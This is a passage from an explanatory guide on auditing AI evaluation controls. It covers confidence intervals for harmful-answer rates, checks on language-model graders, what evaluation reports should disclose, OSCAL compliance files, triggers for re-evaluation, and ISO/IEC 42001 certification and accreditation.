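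| Test | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Observed rate below 5%? | Upper end below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 harmful in 400 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | Yes | No |
| 30 harmful in 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% | Yes | Yes |

Both tests pass under a rule based on the observed rate, but only the larger one passes under a rule based on the upper end, because the smaller test doesn't rule out a true rate above 5 per cent.

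The choice of rule also changes a developer's incentives. Suppose a model's true rate is 6 per cent, which is over the limit. If only the observed rate counts, the model passes a test of 400 requests nearly one time in four and a test of 20 requests about two times in three, so the developer has a better chance of passing by testing less. If the upper end of the interval counts, no model can pass a test of fewer than 73 requests, even with a perfect score, and a larger test improves an acceptable model's chance of passing. Under this rule, however, good models sometimes fail. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass the 400-request test a little under half the time and the 1,000-request test about 88 per cent of the time. A developer that adopts this rule should therefore plan for the larger test.

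The control has to name the formula as well. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 12 failures in 400 it gives an upper end of 4.7 per cent, so the model passes. The Wilson formula with a one-sided 95 per cent bound, where z is 1.645, also gives 4.7 per cent. The choice, like that of the measure of agreement, has to be made before the result is known. Wilson is the safer default for rare failures because the textbook interval has zero width when a test finds none. For 0 failures in 20, the textbook formula gives an upper end of 0 per cent, while the two-sided 95 per cent Wilson interval gives 16 per cent.

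An interval of this kind matters only if the limit is meant to hold for similar requests beyond the test, which Keller and colleagues call generalised accuracy. It covers only random variation in which requests were sampled, and assumes that every mark is right. Suppose grader A had done the marking, with the same error rates as before. On 1,000 answers of which 50 are harmful, it would catch 30 and wrongly flag about 45, giving a rate of 7.5 per cent instead of 5. In the sample of 200, where 15 per cent of the answers were harmful, it reported 13 per cent. The same grader can make one model look worse than it is and another look better, so knowing that a grader "tends to be strict" isn't enough. Either people should confirm the marks, or the team should correct the rate for the grader's errors before applying the limit.

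### The strong version

With the arithmetic settled, the developer can write the grader control properly. All the figures are invented, and another developer could defend different ones.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Validate graders | The grader misses no more than one harmful answer in five. |
| Scope | Automated graders | Every language-model grader whose marks support a release decision or a statement to a customer, including graders hosted by a vendor |
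| Owner | The evaluation team | The head of evaluations, who can withhold results, with a named deputy |
| Activity | Compare with human judgement | Draw 200 scored answers at random. Two security specialists mark them without seeing the grader's marks, and a third settles disagreements. Also run the grader on 100 answers that specialists have already confirmed as harmful and that nobody has used to tune it. |
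| Frequency | Periodically | Before each release, and whenever the grader's model, prompt or rubric changes |
| Pass criterion | None | The grader catches at least 88 of the 100 harmful answers, and wrongly flags no more than 5% of the harmless answers in the random sample. |
| Record | "Documents the results" | The answers, every individual mark with its time, the random seed for the draw, the grader's version and prompt, the calculation, and the dated sign-off |
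| Response to failure | Corrective action where appropriate | Nobody outside the team uses the grader's results. People mark all the answers, or the team repairs the grader and repeats the check on fresh answers. The failed check stays on file. |

The activity uses two samples. The random sample is the representative one that the network's guidance calls for, and it shows how the grader behaves on ordinary output. It will usually contain too few harmful answers to estimate a catch rate, so the second sample supplies 100 of them. The pass mark is 88 because that is the smallest number for which the lower end of the Wilson interval stays above 80 per cent, as the objective requires. Grader A would fail because of its misses, and Grader B mainly because of its false alarm rate of 13 per cent.

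The design could still overstate how well the grader catches a new model's harmful answers. The 100 harmful answers may come from an older model or one with its safeguards off, and such answers may be more blatant, and so easier to catch, than the ones a new model gives. Replacing part of the set after each release helps, as does closely examining any harmful answer in the random sample that the grader missed.

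The rule about failed checks exists because a team could repeat a check until it passes. A grader whose true catch rate is only 80 per cent passes by luck about one time in 40. If the team may try ten times with fresh answers and keep the best result, the chance rises to more than one in five. An auditor will draw the right conclusion only if all ten attempts are still in the file. Two recommendations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science help here. One is to tag each log with the purpose of the run, so that a reader can tell a debugging run from a final one. The other is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model.

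If an answer takes three minutes to judge, each of the two specialists spends ten hours on the random sample before every release. A small evaluator may not have three security specialists. The PCAOB accepts that smaller companies can reach the same objective by other means, and an auditor then judges whether the alternative works. A reasonable substitute would be to have a member of staff mark the answers and then hire one outside specialist to mark them too, as long as neither sees the other's marks.

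### Showing that the control worked

A good control can be turned into a list of yes-or-no questions. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out a suitable format. It is a NIST guide for checking contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and it turns each requirement into a set of "determination statements". Where a requirement leaves a value for the organisation to choose, the first statement is that the organisation has chosen one. For a rule restricting powerful computer accounts to certain staff, an assessor first checks whether the organisation has defined who those staff are, then whether the accounts are restricted to them.

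The assessor can examine documents, interview people or test something by running it. For the grader control, the list might look like this:

| Determine whether | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| the developer fixed the pass criterion before the check | The dated text of the control and its earlier versions | The owner | Not needed |
| two specialists marked a random sample without seeing the grader's marks | The marks and their times, and the log of who opened the grader's file | Each specialist, separately | Draw the sample again from the recorded seed |
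| the grader met the criterion, or the team withheld its results | The calculation, the sign-off and the release record | The release manager | Recompute the catch rate from the individual marks |

Ross and Pillitteri stress that their lists of documents and people are options to select from, and that an organisation needn't produce every item. The assessor's finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second may also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. So a developer that ran the check faithfully but lost the recorded marks can get the same finding as one that never ran it.

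The PCAOB ranks four sources of evidence about a control from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. For the grader, performing the control again could mean giving 20 of the old answers to a new specialist and comparing the marks. This takes an hour and can expose problems that don't show in the paperwork, such as two tired specialists who agreed with each other on everything.

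How often a control runs limits how much an operating test can find. A bank may run a control every working day, giving an auditor 250 instances a year to sample from, while a developer with four releases a year provides only four. PCAOB allows that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, but one missed check in four is hard to dismiss. The standard also gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period. A developer that adopts the strong version in November can pass a design test in December, but it will have almost no evidence of the control's operation.

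A year without customer complaints or reports of harmful answers does not prove that the grader is sound. In accounting, the PCAOB does not allow an auditor to infer that a control works because the accounts turned out to contain no errors. The inference is probably even weaker in AI, since people who get useful help with a break-in have no reason to report it.

### What an evaluation report must contain

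The control's records stay with the developer. What customers, regulators and often auditors see is the evaluation report, and a report can be accurate in every sentence yet useless as evidence. Suppose the developer hires an outside evaluator to repeat its test. These are six things the report needs, with invented entries:

| Item | Too vague to check | Usable as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "The latest model" | Version 4.1, build of 3 September, hosted by the developer, safeguards on, temperature 0.7 |
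| Access | "Full cooperation" | The same access as a customer, for ten working days; no version without safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | "Extensive prompting" | 40 hours of work on prompts, using 100 requests kept apart from the final test |
| Protocol | "An industry-standard test" | 1,000 requests, one attempt each; the grader's version, prompt and rubric; the human check of the grader |
| Uncertainty | "3% harmful" | 30 in 1,000; 95% Wilson interval 2.1% to 4.3%, not counting grader error |
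| Conflicts of interest | "An independent evaluator" | A fixed fee from the developer, one earlier contract, and a right for the developer to correct facts but not to delay publication |

The version comes first because it ties the report to a product. If the developer released a build of 20 September, a report on the build of 3 September doesn't cover it, and an auditor can quickly see this by comparing the build dates. The entries on access and elicitation matter most when the result is reassuring. An evaluator who had ten days and tested the model only with its safeguards on can report what it did under those conditions, but has learned little about what it would do for an attacker who bypassed them.

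Canada's institute has published the fullest official advice on what reports should contain, in *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian ministry for innovation, science and economic development. It proposes that reports include at least five items: the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation with the necessary statistics, and any potential conflicts of interest. How much more an evaluator should disclose depends on how much harm the system could do.

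If a model graded the answers, the report should give the model's version and prompt and say how much of its grading people checked, because a model that counts refusals can consistently overcount or undercount them. The report should say when the test questions were written, since the correct answer to a question such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes. It should also say whether the test imitates a typical user who asks once or an attacker who asks in hundreds of different ways. If each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

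ISED also wants confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74 to 89 per cent. ISED doesn't name a formula, but the interval matches Wilson's, while the textbook formula gives 76 to 90. ISED warns that a second model scoring 87 might be no better, because the two intervals overlap. The warning is sensible, but overlap is a poor pass criterion, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. A control that requires a new model to be no worse than the old one should test the difference between their scores directly.

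### What reports and frameworks leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined how much of this context evaluators disclose and how much they are asked to disclose. They call a formal evaluation of a model an "audit" and the people who conduct it "auditors". An audit card is a structured account of the circumstances of an audit, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, what safeguards protected the integrity of the process, and what review took place. Throughout, it should state the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

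They drew these headings from 25 earlier papers and refined them through expert interviews. They then scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, only on how thoroughly each disclosed a matter, so a report could get full marks for review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why. Most reports disclosed reasonably well what the evaluators tested and how. Only seven of the 20 specified the access or resources the evaluators had. Three gave details about how evaluators were selected, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and even those tended to describe the people hired for human comparison tests, not the evaluators themselves. No report specified what would make its findings out of date.

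That last omission is easy to fix by adding a sentence such as "These results lapse if the developer retrains the model, changes its safeguards or gives it new tools." An auditor can then reject the report as out of date after any of these changes, instead of having to treat it as valid indefinitely.

Staufer and colleagues chose 21 governance frameworks based on whether they came from a major jurisdiction, how much authority the issuing institution had, and how directly they influenced model evaluations. The set has six national or EU regimes, nine other norms (including NIST's AI RMF and guidance from the British and Japanese institutes), and six company policies. A regime or norm scored a point for a matter only if it explicitly required or recommended reporting it; mentioning that the matter was important was not enough.

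Fifteen of the 21 documents called for a description of what was evaluated. Eight called for information about the integrity of the process, such as how the auditors were chosen and paid. Two, the EU's rules and the *International AI Safety Report*, called for details of the resources and access given to auditors.

The counts come from a selection of influential documents, not a sample of all frameworks. Three are declarations from international summits, which nobody would expect to specify the contents of a test report. Excluding those three gives eight of 18 and two of 18, so the finding about access barely changes. Several documents have also changed since the study, which scored the third draft of the EU's Code rather than the final version, and an American executive order that the government had already repealed. The study is out of date as a measure of today's rules, but it is still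 a good guide to what drafters forget.

A developer that takes its reporting requirements from a framework will probably get the model version and the method, but will have to add access, resources and conflicts of interest itself. The checklist in *Audit Cards* is a convenient source of wording and lists its questions in order of importance. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling it in takes time that small evaluators may not have, and that a completed card doesn't prove that its contents are true. For example, an evaluator that had six working days could report ten. The control should therefore require a document to support each entry, such as the access log or the contract.

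### Evidence that can't be public

ISED's starting point is as much transparency as possible, but full disclosure would sometimes do harm, so it would withhold test sets with dangerous content, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and questions that later models might train on. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion of a test set substantially reduces that last risk.

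Its solution is to give different readers different versions. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses, to fix them. Instead of including a dangerous test set, the public version can describe how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with a few harmless synthetic examples.

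An auditor doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so the control should specify in advance what the auditor may see and how. For the grader check, the auditor needs the individual marks and the calculation, which are harmless without the answers. To repeat part of the control, a specialist on the audit team also needs some of the answers, and can read them on the developer's premises without taking copies. If the developer doesn't allow this, the auditor can recompute the catch rate but can't tell whether the specialists' marks were right.

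## Recording the controls and keeping them current

An auditor who recomputes the grader's catch rate needs the specialists' marks and the control's wording on the day they made them. A dated folder is enough for one control and four releases a year. A developer with 80 controls drawn from six frameworks needs a better system, because an institute will eventually change a sentence in its guidance and the developer will need to know which results depend on it. In a spreadsheet, the links between guidance, controls and results are usually typed text, so they break when someone renames a control.

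### OSCAL

NIST designed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) to solve this problem in cybersecurity. It is a set of file formats in which controls and findings carry unique identifiers that other files can point to. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, explain that the same content can take the form of XML, JSON or YAML, three common text formats, and that software can convert between them without losing anything. Six of OSCAL's models, or kinds of file, follow a control from its wording to its repair. The entries for the grader are invented:

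| Model | What it holds | For the grader check |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | A library of controls | The strong version of the grader control |
| Profile | A selection of controls for one purpose | The controls for models sold in the EU |
| Component definition | How a tool or product meets particular controls | How the evaluation software draws the sample and saves the seed |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | Run the grader on 100 harmful answers before release 4.2 |
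| Assessment results | Findings, values and times | Caught 84 of 100, and needed 88: not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open failures and the repairs due | Repair the grader, then repeat the check on fresh answers |

Software can trace an open repair back to the failed finding and the control, or list every result that depends on a given control. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) notes that the catalogue can also leave values such as review intervals as parameters for each organisation to fill in. The bracketed parts of the three grader statements would work well as parameters.

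A seventh model, the system security plan, describes how one system meets its controls. The eighth, control mapping, arrived with version 1.2.0 in December 2025, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2025). It stores the relations and rationales of IR 8477 and can also record the mapper's confidence and the controls that have no link. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* tells users to infer nothing from a missing link. The "coverage" field, a number between 0 and 1, needs some caution because the only method NIST defines for it is an estimate "with no strict formula".

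A mapping file can include a hash of each document it refers to. A hash is a short code computed from the document's contents, and it changes whenever the document does. Software can then detect that an institute has replaced its guidance, although a person still has to judge whether the change matters.

### An OSCAL catalogue for the EU AI Act

Iorga and Nguyen list several security documents that NIST has published in OSCAL, but no AI framework. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (April 2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues present what they call the first OSCAL catalogue for the EU AI Act. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

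OSCAL's assessment plans describe tasks for people, so the team added 16 properties, some of which a program can act on. A control now specifies a metric, a comparison and a limit, for example "disparate impact, at least, 0.8". Other properties specify when the check runs, which risk and policy it relates to, and whether a failure is logged, triggers a warning or stops the training. Three more record why the limit is defensible, how much remaining risk is acceptable and whom the organisation consulted. These three are probably the most useful to an auditor, because the limit alone doesn't show why somebody chose it.

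To use the system, a developer adds two calls to their training code. The software looks up each metric in a library of 104 functions, computes it and writes the outcome to an OSCAL results file. A failure also creates an entry in the action plan. Meanwhile, seven probes record information such as software versions and hashes of the data and the model.

The first test used a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and a simple statistical model:

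| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by gender, in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by age, in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

Disparate impact is one group's rate of an outcome divided by another group's rate. The age check failed and correctly produced an action item. The team then reweighted the data to correct for gender only, so the age problem remained.

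The gender check is less reassuring. The paper also gives the underlying rates, 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, and their ratio of 0.787 would fail the check. Those rates match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as *bad* credit risks. The shares labelled as good risks are 64.84 and 72.32 per cent, and their ratio of about 0.90 passes. None of the 16 properties specifies which outcome counts as favourable, so unless the metric's code does, two auditors with the same file and data could reach opposite verdicts.

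The second test ran a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. It produced 37 results across age and gender groups, but the paper doesn't report the scores. The test therefore shows that the software works with a very different kind of model, but it tells us little about whether the checks are good.

The system covers Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which apply to high-risk systems. It leaves out providers' organisational duties under Articles 16 and 17, and general-purpose models with systemic risk. The team has not tested it on language models, and it has labels for monitoring after release but no monitoring software. Part of the grader control would still fit, because "harmful answers caught, at least, 0.88" has the same form as a fairness limit, but the rule that specialists mark answers without seeing the grader's marks would remain ordinary text.

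Cilla Ugarte and colleagues chose OSCAL partly for its institutional adoption, and write that FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American federal agencies, requires it. But FedRAMP reported in an early 2026 proposal that none of the more than 100 authorisations it had processed by its traditional route in 2025 used OSCAL. It proposed to require machine-readable files from all providers on that route, but most commenters worried about the complexity. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) then limited the full requirement to the highest-security class and left the structure of the files to industry. Users have told the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) project that the format is too complex and ambiguous and has too few tools. A small evaluator with 20 controls may do better with a table under version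 control, as long as every row has a permanent identifier.

### Letting a language model propose the links

Storing links is easier than drawing them. A language model can propose hundreds in minutes, but some will be wrong and a few may cite clauses that don't exist. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, describe a system for security and privacy rules in which a model may propose a link but fixed rules decide whether to accept it. A proposal has to pass three tests:

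1. Both requirements exist in the system's database.
2. The proposed relation is one of the permitted types.
3. The link is consistent with the references that NIST has published between its own framework and other standards.

The system flags anything else as a probable hallucination. The first test catches invented clause numbers, but only the third can catch a link that is plausible but wrong. The third test needs a published reference to compare with, and an institute's new sentence about graders wouldn't have one, so a person would have to review the link. A strict version of this test would also reject reasonable links. Of seven links the researchers asserted themselves, four matched NIST's references exactly and three led to a neighbouring control in the same family.

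The language model is an optional part of AspisAI, and the researchers report no results for it. Their results cover 26 requirements from ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the British Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data protection law. The researchers linked 23 of the 26 to a requirement in another standard. They then invented an electricity company, NorthGrid, wrote evidence for it and hid three gaps in that evidence.

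AspisAI checks each piece of evidence against a list of conditions. The verdict is "compliant" if all the conditions are true, "non-compliant" if none are, and "partial" otherwise. One rule required encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit, and coverage of at least 95 per cent. NorthGrid had both kinds of encryption but only 85 per cent coverage, so the verdict was "partial" and the output identified coverage as the unmet condition. The system gave the expected verdict in all 11 such evaluations and found all three gaps.

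These scores mean less than they seem to, as Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues acknowledge. One author wrote the rules, the evidence and the right answers, so they were likely to agree. Finding a planted gap also doesn't show that the system would find one nobody had anticipated. A further test provides better evidence, though from a single project, because it used real security data on the open-source project Prometheus. The system passed Prometheus on eight of ten controls and found two actual weaknesses, unsigned releases and unrepaired vulnerabilities in third-party code.

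Deliberate attempts to break the system showed a more serious limit, which is that it accepts evidence a firm merely declares. Typing "95" into the coverage field is enough to pass. FedRAMP's proposal would encourage providers to replace written accounts with data collected directly from their own systems, and would not count a generative model's output as such data. For the grader check, this data could include the grader's version, the random seed and the log of who opened which file, but it couldn't confirm that the specialists read the answers carefully.

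The "partial" verdict would also work badly for the grader control. Suppose the control has four conditions: two sets of human marks, a dated sign-off, at least 88 of 100 harmful answers caught, and no more than 5 per cent false alarms. Grader A, which misses 40 per cent of harmful answers, would meet the other three conditions and score 0.75, even though it fails the developer's own control.

### What reopens a control

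An annual review is too slow for evaluations, and so is the three-year life of a typical certificate. The European Code of Practice expects signatories to set the triggers for evaluations in advance, and to update their safety frameworks after new risks, incidents or significant changes to a model or its surroundings, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer could start from this list:

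| Event | What to reopen | Mark on the old results |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or changed safeguards | The evaluation | Valid for the old version only |
| New grader model, prompt or rubric | The grader check | In doubt from the date of the change until the check passes |
| Saturated benchmark, on which every model scores near the top | The choice of test | Correct, but no use for comparing the best models |
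| Leaked benchmark, with questions in public view | The choice of test | In doubt for models trained after the leak |
| Draft guidance made final, or replaced | The statements, then their mappings | Checked against the draft of a given date |
| Changed law, or new edition of a standard | The mappings, scope and deadlines | Checked against the earlier text |
| Incident that the control should have prevented | The control's design | Under review |

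Some of these events are easy to miss. A vendor may update a hosted grader without telling anyone, so the developer should have the software log the grader's version with every run. If the developer finds a change but can't date it, every mark given since the version was last confirmed is in doubt.

A mapping can also go out of date when neither text has changed. On 24 June 2026, FedRAMP launched a rule on how cloud providers should evaluate changes to their services and linked it to NIST's security controls. On 13 October, in a preview edition of its rules, FedRAMP added a link to CM-4, the control on analysing the impact of changes. A firm that copied the links in June and then checked only for new wording would have missed the added link.

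Legal dates change often enough to need their own field. The April paper gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* recommends keeping jurisdiction-specific details separate from the shared core of a control, so that a new deadline changes only one value.

### Who decides, and what happens to old results

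FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) offers a working model for sorting changes. Providers sort their own changes, keep a record of how they did it, and follow different rules for each kind:

- *Routine recurring* changes, such as ordinary software patches, need no notice.
- *Adaptive* changes, which take some planning and checking, need a notice within ten business days after they are complete.
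- *Transformative* changes, which alter the service's risks, need a first notice at least 30 business days beforehand and a second at least ten days beforehand, with further notices afterwards.

Each notice includes the reason for the change, an explanation of its category, and the approver's name and title. In an emergency, the provider may make the change first and send the paperwork later.

An AI developer should sort changes by which evidence they undermine, rather than copy FedRAMP's categories unaltered. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an approved AI service, provided that this doesn't expose customers' data to new services. Notice after the change is reasonable if the concern is data security, but a new model can change every result in an evaluation report, so the developer needs to test it before release.

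The head of evaluations, who owns the grader control, can decide alone to repeat a check. Skipping a check or lowering the pass mark from 88 should require the signature of someone who isn't responsible for the release date. If the control is part of a framework published under SB 53, lowering the pass mark may also count as a material change.

The developer should never overwrite an old control or result. OSCAL files can point to their previous version and record who approved the new one and when. FedRAMP requires providers to keep past notices available for 12 months, which is too short for a company that the EU's AI Office could pursue for five years.

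Results also need a mark that shows whether old and new ones can be compared. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the policy for a collection of more than 200 tests that run on the British institute's Inspect software, gives each test a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when only the way of running the test has changed. If one model scored 62 per cent on version 2-A and its successor scores 70 per cent on 3-A, the whole gain could come from the new version of the test. The developer can check by running both models on the same version, and Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old one. The number covers the test and its code, so the grader's version needs its own entry.

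If a hospital bought its triage assistant on the strength of a result now in doubt, the developer has to tell the hospital, because marking the result in the developer's own files doesn't help a customer who already has the report. The developer can do this quickly only if it recorded who received which version.

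## Auditing and certifying the controls

A hospital that learns that one of its supplier's old results is in doubt will probably ask whether anyone outside the company checks such results. Suppliers increasingly answer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Tesseract Academy says is becoming the default answer to buyers' questions about AI governance. An outside certification body issues the certificate after auditing the supplier's AI management system under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems.

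### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit runs

The developer starts by defining the scope, which is the set of activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. The scope may be the whole company or only the team behind its customer-service chatbot. A certificate that covers only the chatbot gives a hospital no assurance about a triage assistant it is buying.

The developer next prepares the Statement of Applicability. It determines which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the 38 in Annex A to avoid missing any, and explains why it included or excluded each one. The developer would list the grader check here as its own addition. Auditors work through this document, so what they examine depends largely on what it contains. They can challenge a poor reason for excluding a control, but they have little reason to look for a grader check that the developer never listed.

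Clause 9 also requires the developer to audit itself and present the results to senior management. Only after that do outside auditors conduct their own audit, in two stages.

In stage 1, the auditors mostly review documents. They check that the scope, risk assessment, Statement of Applicability and procedures are consistent with each other, and that the developer is ready for a full audit. They might notice, for instance, that the listed owner of the grader control left in June. The developer can correct this before the auditors return.

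In stage 2, auditors interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documents and whether the system works. For the grader control, they might ask for the specialists' marks and the sign-offs from two of the last four releases, and ask the head of evaluations what happened the last time a grader failed.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, whether it comes from the standard or from the company's own rules. Auditors grade it as major if it casts doubt on the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise as minor. Several minor ones about the same requirement can add up to a major one. Some invented findings:

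| Finding | Likely grade | What has to happen before the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The team ran the grader check before all four releases but lost one sign-off. | Minor | The certification body accepts a plan to fix it. |
| The team skipped the check before three of four releases, and nobody noticed. | Major | The developer fixes the cause, and the certification body verifies the repair. |
| The grader met the developer's 90 per cent agreement rule but missed 40 per cent of the harmful answers. | Possibly none | Nothing, unless an auditor questions whether the rule works. |

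If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and a fuller recertification audit has to take place before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit needn't cover every control, and even when it covers the grader check, an auditor who samples two of four releases leaves the other two unexamined. The developer has to report major changes to its management system between visits, but a new model version doesn't necessarily count as one.

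### What the certificate attests

The certificate attests that an organisation's AI management system met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, within a stated scope, as far as the auditors could tell from their samples. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, explains in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not certify products or services".

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no test results, and it doesn't show how often a model gives harmful answers, whether the evaluation team chose a sensible test, or whether the developer complies with the AI Act. A developer could measure a harmful-answer rate of 8 per cent, compare it with its own limit of 10 per cent, record the decision to release, and keep its certificate. The auditors would check that the developer had set the limit by a proper process, but the standard doesn't specify a limit of its own.

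A certificate still has some value to the hospital. A certified developer has made specific people responsible for its AI, has a procedure for dealing with failures, and is audited by an outsider every year. If a result is wrong, such a company is more likely to find out and to know whom to tell.

### Who checks the certifiers

Anyone can print a certificate, so national accreditation bodies assess the firms that issue them. The main ones here are ANAB in the United States, which belongs to ANSI, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. They use ISO/IEC 17021-1 together with a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI, including on auditors' competence. The order of events matters to anyone holding an older certificate:

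- **December 2023.** ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, as ANSI confirms. ANAB opened its accreditation programme for certifiers the following month.
- **September 2024.** ANAB accredited its first certifier, the American firm Schellman. Tesseract Academy gives the date as 24 September, which fits the report of 2 October in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024).
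- **December 2024.** RvA accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company, as BSI (2024) announced on the 9th.
- **July 2025.** ISO/IEC 42006 came out, according to ISO (2025). Tesseract Academy puts it on the 7th.
- **November 2025.** BSI announced its UKAS accreditation. Tesseract Academy dates the announcement to the 17th, and it reached the South African press on the 25th in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).
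- **March 2026.** ANAB accredited BSI too, which according to BSI (2026) made it the first certifier with all three accreditations.

Certifiers could therefore sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about 19 months before the rules written for these certifiers existed. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already applied, and ANAB and RvA had assessed certifiers under it, so Tesseract Academy's summary overstates the gap when it describes certificates "with no scheme behind them". But those early accreditations lacked a common, detailed account of what an AI auditor needs to know. An early certificate still has some value, but a buyer has less reason to assume that the auditors could have recognised a bad grader.

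Some certificates also predate their issuer's accreditation. A-LIGN, another American certifier, certified the video company Synthesia before gaining its ANAB accreditation. It then announced that Synthesia and other customers would now have accredited certification.

### What to ask a certified supplier for

1. **The certificate itself**, with its number, exact scope, and dates of issue and expiry. Check that the scope includes the product on offer.
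2. **The certifier's accreditation**: which body granted it, and when it began to cover ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation for security or quality certificates doesn't carry over.
3. **The Statement of Applicability**, or at least the list of excluded controls.
4. **The latest surveillance audit**: its date, and any open nonconformities that affect the product.
5. **The evaluation report for the version on offer**, since the certificate can't replace it.
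6. **A promise of notice** if the certificate lapses, its scope shrinks or a reported result comes into doubt.

Tesseract Academy recommends asking for the certificate number, the accreditation details and the Statement together, because a buyer can't check much with only one of them. Public registers don't help as much as they should. In August 2026 Tesseract searched 9,278 records from UKAS's register and found no mention of 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. The international database of certificates, IAF CertSearch, doesn't let users list certificates by certifier. The buyer should therefore ask the certifier for its accreditation schedule, which lists what its accreditation covers.

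Suppliers may refuse to share the Statement or the audit findings, citing confidentiality. Letting the buyer read them under a non-disclosure agreement is a fair compromise. If a supplier won't even name the controls it excluded, the buyer can't tell what the certificate covers.

### Certifying an organisation, certifying a product, accrediting a laboratory

Management-system certification is only one of the established forms of outside assurance, and evaluation results fit better elsewhere.

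| Form of assurance | Standard for the assessor | What an outsider examines | What a customer could then read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | The developer's policies, roles and processes | "The developer's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001." |
| Certification of a product | ISO/IEC 17065 | A product, process or service, against a fixed list of requirements | "Triage assistant 4.1 meets the requirements of this scheme." |
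| Accreditation of a testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory's staff, methods and records for named tests | "A laboratory competent in this test found 30 harmful answers in 1,000." |

A hospital would probably want a certified product, and a few certification schemes have appeared. BSI is now accredited to assess high-risk biometric systems under the EU AI Act, including those that infer emotions. In October it launched schemes for biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Germany's technical inspection associations will move a joint programme from pilot to regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The programme certifies AI systems as a particular customer uses them, and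 its pilot partners included the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-advice service.

A product certifier needs a pass mark. People can agree on one for a narrow use such as matching faces at a gate, but nobody has settled how many harmful answers in 1,000 are acceptable from a general-purpose model, and the acceptable number surely depends on who is using the model and for what. The certificate also covers only one version, so the developer would need a new assessment for every update unless there were an agreed rule on minor changes.

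Laboratory accreditation avoids that problem because a laboratory can report a measurement without judging whether the product is good enough. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories that test drinking water and the strength of steel, requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep records that would let someone repeat the work, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. The laboratory's report must state that the results apply only to the items tested. The institutes ask much the same of evaluators.

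Under the standard, a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must document its *decision rule*, which specifies how it takes uncertainty into account, such as whether it judges a model by the observed rate or by the upper end of the interval. The laboratory and its customer agree on the rule beforehand, and the report states which one the laboratory applied.

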